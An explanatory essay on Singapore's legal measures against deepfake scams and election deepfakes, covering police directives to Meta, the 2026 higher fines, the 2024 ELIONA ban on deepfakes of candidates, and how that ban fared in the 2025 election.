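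The police issued the first such directive to Meta on 24 September 2025. Over the previous year or so, they had disrupted about 2,000 Facebook advertisements and accounts that impersonated senior office-holders, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025). Meta had six days to strengthen its facial recognition in Singapore and start prioritising reports from users there. If it failed to comply without a reasonable excuse, a court could fine it up to S$1 million, plus up to S$100,000 for each day the offence continued after conviction.

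Facial recognition compares the faces in an advertisement with stored pictures of the people Meta has to protect. A match doesn't prove fraud, because news outlets and the government also use the prime minister's picture. Meta still has to work out who posted the advertisement and what it promotes. Users can report some of the fraudulent advertisements the software misses, but only after seeing them.

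Meta replied that it already did much of this. In the South China Morning Post's *Meta risks US$775,600 fine if it ignores Singapore order*, a spokesperson cited the company's facial recognition, investment in review teams and checks on advertisers. A Meta executive said the facial recognition covered nearly 500,000 public figures worldwide, according to Tech Edition's *Meta receives first online harms order in Singapore* (2025). Meta and the government had also argued in February 2024, when Sun Xueling, then a minister of state, accused the company of refusing to adopt stronger safeguards. Meta said it was disappointed by her remarks but was reviewing the ministry's proposals.

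Meta had also agreed to check its advertisers more widely. Reports of scam advertisements on Facebook rose by 12% during a trial in the second half of 2024 (Chia, 2025, *Facebook advertisers must verify their identities by end-June*). Meta then required every advertiser to upload an official identity document by the end of June 2025. Three months later, the police still thought a directive was necessary.

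It was not immediately clear whether Meta had met the September deadline. When the MP Andre Low asked in October, Home Affairs Minister K. Shanmugam said the police would judge compliance after Meta sent in its documents at the end of the month (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Whether Meta Complied with Implementation Directive*, 2025).

By January the police had seen fewer Facebook scams that used the listed office-holders, but scammers had switched to people not on the list, according to the ministry's second notice, also titled *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026). The notice gave no figures for either change. The police responded on 27 January with a second directive, which extended the protection in stages.

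| Directive | People protected | Deadline for Meta |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | Key government office-holders | 30 September 2025 |
| 27 January 2026 | All other government office-holders | 31 January 2026 |
| 27 January 2026 | People the police judge to be at high risk | 28 February 2026 |
| 27 January 2026 | Notable Facebook users in Singapore | 30 June 2026 |

The switch shows how easily scammers can replace one face with another. That doesn't mean the first directive failed, because each change should make the scams less credible. A prime minister is more persuasive than a minor celebrity, and once Meta protects everyone well known, the remaining faces won't persuade many investors.

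The police recorded 1,772 scams by fake government officials in the first half of 2025 and 1,363 in the first half of 2026, a drop of 23%. The police say the directives have reduced impersonation scams on Facebook, which seems plausible, but these totals also include scams by fake police officers who telephone their victims. Better screening of Facebook advertisements could not have stopped the Zoom fraud, which took place after both directives and reached its victim through WhatsApp and e-mail.

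A July analysis from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) criticised Singapore's laws on deepfakes, including this Act, as reactive, because the authorities act only after a crime. This criticism is fair for takedowns but less fair for the directives, since the police ordered Meta to prevent fake advertisements from appearing. The advertising rules that the police announced in August 2026 are also preventive. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok must check advertisers' identities against government-issued records and block advertisements from unlicensed financial firms. Experts told Kenny Chee (2026) of The Straits Times that they expected the rules to have a great impact, but warned that scammers might exploit a legitimate company's advertisements by posing as its representatives.

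### A maximum fine of S$10 million

On 9 September 2026 Parliament passed the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill, which raised the maximum fine for ignoring a directive or code of practice from S$1 million to S$10 million, and the daily fine for a continuing offence from S$100,000 to S$300,000. Goh Pei Ming, the senior minister of state for home affairs, called the S$10 million maximum the highest fixed penalty in Singapore's statutes, according to David Sun (2026) in *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws*.

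This is still not much money for Meta. Biometric Update's *Singapore tells Meta to expand facial recognition* put the company's revenue from deepfake advertisements in the billions. The daily fine may be a stronger deterrent, since a year of non-compliance after conviction would cost up to S$110 million. But the fines are for failing to adopt the required safeguards, so a platform that installed everything the police asked for would owe nothing if it missed a convincing fake of the prime minister.

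The law also lets the police issue new orders that could help against frauds like the one on Zoom. The police can require banks, telecoms companies and online services to hand over information about suspicious accounts. They can also have an account disabled for up to 30 days, extendable once for the same length, even before any money has moved. If the police had already identified the company account that received the S$4.9 million, such an order could have blocked the transfers, however convincing the call was.

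The same speed could hurt innocent people. Abdul Muhaimin Abdul Malik, an MP, warned during the debate that low earners with frozen accounts might miss their rent. Goh promised ways to appeal and said people would still have access to money for daily expenses. He said the ministry would publish the details before the police began using the new orders.

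## What does the 2024 ban on deepfakes of election candidates cover, and how did it fare?

One article by Tham on deepfakes has turned up, but none on Singapore's election ban. Chin Soo Fang wrote The Straits Times' reports on the Bill and its passage. In *Fighting deepfakes with content ‘nutrition labels’*, published a month after Singapore's general election of May 2025, Tham (2025) opened with laws in the European Union and California. She interviewed Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at the software company Adobe and wants online content to carry something like the labels on packaged food. Tham called this a bold vision and "a tall order".

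The ban is part of the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act 2024, or ELIONA, which took effect in January 2025. It is narrower than the temporary deepfake ban that Chia had reported was under discussion. Teo (2024), in *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*, said the government had considered banning all political deepfakes during elections but saw nothing wrong with uses such as improving the background of a campaign picture with AI.

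### What makes a fake illegal

Teo (2024), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*, listed four conditions. Content is illegal only if it meets all of them:

- It is online election advertising.
- Someone generated or altered it digitally.
- It shows a candidate saying or doing something that he or she did not say or do.
- It is realistic enough that some members of the public would reasonably believe it.

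"Advertising" here includes anything online that seems intended to help or harm a candidate's or party's chances, so an unpaid TikTok video can qualify. The ban also covers content altered without AI, such as by Photoshop, dubbing or splicing.

The alteration can be small. One example in the Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024) is a video that adds a long pause between two sentences the candidate really spoke. In another, a candidate speaking on vacant land promised to build public housing there, but the video shows him making the same promise at a temple.

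The test for realism is the vaguest of the four, and Teo admitted that applying it was "not an exact science". She expected cartoons, beauty filters and obvious memes to be allowed. But a fake need not fool most people to meet the test. She said many MPs would find it incredible that the prime minister gives investment tips on social media, yet they had all met residents who fell for such videos.

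The ban also applies to deepfakes that show a candidate favourably. An expert told Chin that India's ruling party had made campaign videos in which one of its politicians appeared to give a speech in dialects he had not recorded it in. A Singaporean candidate who made such a video of himself would probably break the law. Teo said an AI-made video of a candidate reading a speech was illegal even if a person had written the speech.

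According to Teo, labelling a fake as AI-made does not make it legal, because viewers may miss the label and others may remove it. This reasoning is sensible for a small tag in a corner. But if the word "fake" covers half the screen, few people would reasonably believe the video, which makes the reasoning harder to reconcile with the fourth condition.

### Who has protection, and when

The ban runs from the writ, the formal order that starts an election, until polling closes. In 2025 it ran from 15 April to 3 May. Nobody is officially a candidate until Nomination Day, which fell on 23 April, so the law lets people get protection earlier if they pay the election deposit and allow the Elections Department to publish their names. A politician who wants to keep their plans from rivals can withhold consent, but then has no protection until nomination.

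The ban exempts private or domestic messages and election news from authorised news agencies. The government can add exemptions by regulation. People who share a fake have a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had reason to believe that it showed something the candidate did not say or do.

### From a complaint to an order

If a clip seems to show a candidate insulting an ethnic minority, she can submit an online form to the Returning Officer, who runs the election, declaring that she never said it and asking for the clip's removal. The officer's team tests the clip with detection software and considers the result alongside her declaration. If the complaint is valid, the officer can order the person who posted the clip, the platform or an internet provider to remove it, block it in Singapore or limit its spread.

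Anyone can report a fake, but the Returning Officer will normally ask the candidate it depicts for a declaration. Teo said the officer would act without one only in exceptional cases, such as when the facts are widely known.

| Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Publishing a banned fake | S$1,000 fine, 12 months in prison, or both |
| Disobeying an order, for a social media company | S$1 million fine |
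| Disobeying an order, for anyone else | S$1,000 fine, 12 months in prison, or both |
| Knowingly making a false declaration, for a candidate | S$2,000 fine, disqualification from standing and possible loss of the seat |

Singapore already had the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA), which lets ministers order the correction or removal of false statements. During elections, appointed officials exercise these powers instead. POFMA works well when the government knows the facts, such as housing prices. But as a ministry spokesperson told Chin, the government often can't know what a candidate said, and detection software never gives complete certainty. ELIONA therefore relies heavily on the candidate's own word.

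Teo (2025), in *Remarks By Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Press Club Awards 2025*, gave two further reasons. POFMA generally leaves a falsehood online next to the correction, and the correction doesn't reach everyone who saw the original. The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because she had told Parliament that POFMA also allows orders to remove deepfakes. The candidate's declaration is the more important change, mainly because a candidate who lies in the declaration can lose a seat.

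### The fake of Halimah Yacob

On 15 April 2025, the day the election period began, former president Halimah Yacob warned on Facebook about a video in which she seemed to criticise the government. She said it was completely false and that she would go to the police, according to Iau's *Singapore ex-president Halimah Yacob to file police report over anti-government deepfake video*. The fake also imitated her voice. "This is scary," she wrote in a post quoted in Stomp's *Ex-president Halimah Yacob calls out deepfake video of her*.

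The video probably met most of the conditions. A video of a respected former president attacking the government just as an election began could easily have been meant to hurt the ruling People's Action Party (PAP). Halimah thought its makers were trying to influence voters. By her account, it was a digital fake of something she never said, and a convincing copy of her voice would have made it believable to some people. Even if it had first appeared before the writ, anyone who shared it afterwards would have published it during the election period.

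But Halimah, who had left office in 2023, was not standing for Parliament, so the video did not meet the third condition and the ban did not apply. International IDEA's *Singapore Parliamentary Elections, 3 May 2025*, a review by an intergovernmental body that studies elections, wrongly describes the video as a violation of the 2024 rules.

Two PAP MPs, Zhulkarnain Abdul Rahim and Vikram Nair, had raised this gap six months earlier, asking why the Bill didn't cover fakes of influencers or artists endorsing a candidate. Teo replied that it would be hard to decide who was influential enough to protect, especially when someone might become prominent during the campaign. She preferred that the people depicted correct such fakes themselves, as Halimah did.

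This reply isn't very strong, because the law could protect any real person who appears in a realistic fake without measuring that person's influence, since the fake must already count as election advertising. The better argument for covering only candidates is workload. The Returning Officer has less than three weeks, and candidates, unlike influencers, have a seat to lose if they lie in a declaration.

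Halimah could still use other laws. POFMA covers false statements when a correction is in the public interest, and the Protection from Harassment Act helps people harassed or distressed by false content. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy also notes that a new Online Safety Commission was due to start work on 29 June 2026, too late for the election.

### What MPs objected to

Parliament supported the Bill unanimously, but eight MPs raised questions. On behalf of the opposition Workers' Party, He Ting Ru (2024) set out the fullest list of concerns in *Elections Integrity of Online Advertising (Amendment) Bill*, including that a fake could mislead voters long before the election. Yip Hon Weng of the PAP also wanted a longer ban. Teo replied that the ban could not start a fixed number of days before an election, because nobody knows the date until the writ is issued. South Korea can ban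 AI-generated campaign videos for the 90 days before a vote because its election dates are normally fixed.

Teo was right about the timing, but the government could have protected sitting MPs year-round, since everyone knows who they are. The gap matters because many voters decide early. In *Media and Internet Use During General Election 2025*, Soon, Pang and Quek (2026) surveyed 2,071 voters just after the election, and 32.1% said they had decided whom to vote for before the election was announced.

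He Ting Ru also worried about private messages. She pointed to Slovakia's 2023 election, when a fake recording of the candidate Michal Šimečka discussing electoral fraud spread on Telegram channels. Teo answered that a very large group that anyone can join is not private. For other groups, the Returning Officer would consider how many people could see the content, whether the group was closed and how its members knew each other. The ban would therefore cover an open Telegram channel but would not stop people from forwarding a video between family chats, though stopping that would require the authorities to police family conversations.

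He Ting Ru questioned the exemption for news agencies, arguing that journalists can report on a fake without reproducing it, and that readers who only skim the headline and picture may take it for real. Teo said she was puzzled, because He Ting Ru also wanted educational videos about deepfakes, which would probably have to show some. News outlets already reprint images of scams to warn people. Requiring news agencies to put a prominent warning across any fake they show could meet both concerns, but the Bill does not do so.

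The Bill does not define "authorised news agency" or name any, but The Straits Times almost certainly qualifies. Teo based the exemption on news agencies' duty to inform the public, and in the same speech urged voters to rely on the mainstream media. Bloggers who repost a fake to debunk it have no equivalent exemption.

Removing a deepfake in time is a problem in such a short campaign. The Slovak recording appeared two days before the vote, when the media could not report on election developments. Singapore has a similar quiet day before polling. He Ting Ru noted that political scientists mostly doubted the recording alone had cost Šimečka the election. Teo expected platforms to obey an order within hours, but she set no deadline for the Returning Officer to issue one, saying the officer had to balance speed against fairness. A convincing fake posted on the last evening might therefore stay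 up until many people had voted.

Candidates could also abuse the system by claiming that embarrassing but genuine footage is fake. Carol Soon, the media researcher, told Chin about a Turkish candidate who did this with a compromising video. Teo's safeguards against this were the technical tests and the penalties for lying. Someone whose genuine video is removed can appeal to the Returning Officer and then ask a court to review the decision. That could easily take longer than the campaign, so the threat of losing the seat probably deters lying candidates more than the appeal does.

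The PAP's Louis Ng raised the opposite problem, that a candidate who benefits from a fake has little reason to report it. Teo said rivals and members of the public could ask for a review (Chin, 2024, *Bill passed to counter digitally manipulated content, deepfakes during elections*). The Returning Officer would still ask the candidate in the video for a declaration, but could act without one if there was other objective evidence.

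Yip and others asked for assurances that the orders would be impartial. Teo pointed out that the same tests apply to every candidate and that the officer does not consider whom a fake helps. But the officer still has to judge what is realistic, and International IDEA notes that the prime minister, who is normally a candidate, appoints the officer. Publishing each order with reasons would let voters check for bias.

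He Ting Ru doubted that a S$1 million fine would worry companies like Meta. Teo defended it as in line with other laws, including the Online Criminal Harms Act. Parliament has since voted to raise the maximum fine under that Act tenfold, so the election fine now looks low even by Singapore's standards.

### The 2025 general election

No orders are known to have been issued under the deepfake ban during the 2025 election, and there were probably none, because Teo had promised to tell the public about any. Separately, the 2024 Act let the Returning Officer order the removal of election advertising by foreigners. One Malaysian politician was accused of trying to influence the vote through Facebook, which he denied.

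CNA found 73 AI-made or altered videos about the election on TikTok between 15 and 19 April, some of them showing politicians in football kit or imperial robes. (Soon and colleagues credit the count to "Tham, 2025", but this is Davina Tham of CNA, not Irene Tham.) Only 11 were potentially problematic, and seven of those featured Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, according to The Week's *Surge in AI-generated political videos ahead of Singapore general elections* (2025). The most popular, with more than 70,000 plays, combined an AI-generated portrait of Wong with a Thai voiceover and a caption correctly announcing that Parliament had been dissolved. Few voters are likely to have believed that Wong recorded it.

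Teo said in July 2025 that there had been no surge in malicious AI content, and that people had mostly used AI for memes, parodies and light-hearted voiceovers. She was speaking at the ceremony where Tham received her press club award.

The survey's findings are broadly consistent with her account. Of the voters Soon and colleagues questioned, 64.3% said they had rarely or never come across AI-manipulated content during the election. The researchers suggest that there may have been little abuse, or that ELIONA deterred it. They also warn that voters may have failed to recognise fakes. About half were confident they could spot such content, but the researchers cite an earlier experiment in which people greatly overestimated this ability.

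The survey can't separate these explanations. Its question covered AI-manipulated content in general, so a voter who laughed at Wong in a football shirt could count as having seen some, while a voter who believed a perfect fake would not be counted. There was also no earlier election with modern video generators but without a ban to compare this one with. ELIONA may have discouraged some candidates and their supporters, who had the most to lose, but the evidence doesn't show how many.

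In a larger deception, more than 900 fake Facebook accounts posted over 5,000 comments within about a day, according to International IDEA. Marketing-Interactive's *Fake social media accounts target political parties ahead of GE2025* (2025) reports that some accounts targeting political parties used AI-generated pictures to pass as Singaporeans. ELIONA did not cover those pictures because they did not show candidates. The government instead pointed to POFMA and its law against foreign interference, Mothership (2025) reported.

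### The missing code of practice

The next large wave came between elections, so ELIONA did not apply. In February 2026 CNA analysed nearly 300 AI-generated Chinese-language videos on YouTube, and seven in ten attacked Wong. The videos had drawn millions of views since late 2025, according to Malay Mail (2026), and YouTube shut down the channels that CNA had flagged. Even during an election, ELIONA would have covered only videos that showed Wong saying or doing something he had not, but many of the videos CNA analysed spread conspiracy theories about infighting.

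The government can still act between elections. It had blocked 14 posts, mainly in Chinese, that suggested Indians were overrunning Singapore, according to *More fake, AI content entering S'pore's online space* (Hamzah, 2026). It is less clear how the government decides which political deepfakes to leave alone. In May 2026, Workers' Party MP Sylvia Lim asked whether officials tested such videos on vulnerable groups before deciding that they were too obviously fake to need a POFMA order. Teo's ministry, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, replied that it considers a range of factors in each case, but did not say whether it ran any tests (MDDI, 2026).

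Teo had promised a code of practice for this period between elections, which she hoped to issue in 2025. It would require social media companies to deal with manipulated content at all times, including by labelling it. In September 2024, Soon and Quek proposed that the code establish that technology companies owe users a duty of care and should pay for public education about deceptive AI content. They also wanted companies to work with researchers on evidence-based solutions. Access to platform data would have been especially useful to researchers at the 2025 election, because platforms can count how many people watched a fake, while surveys depend on people remembering that they saw one.

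The promised code does not seem to have appeared. In August 2026 the MP Alex Yeo asked whether Singapore would require labels on AI-generated content, the subject of Tham's article 14 months earlier. MDDI (2026) cited two existing codes on harmful content, but not the promised one. It said it would keep watching how the technical standards developed and assess whether to make labels compulsory.
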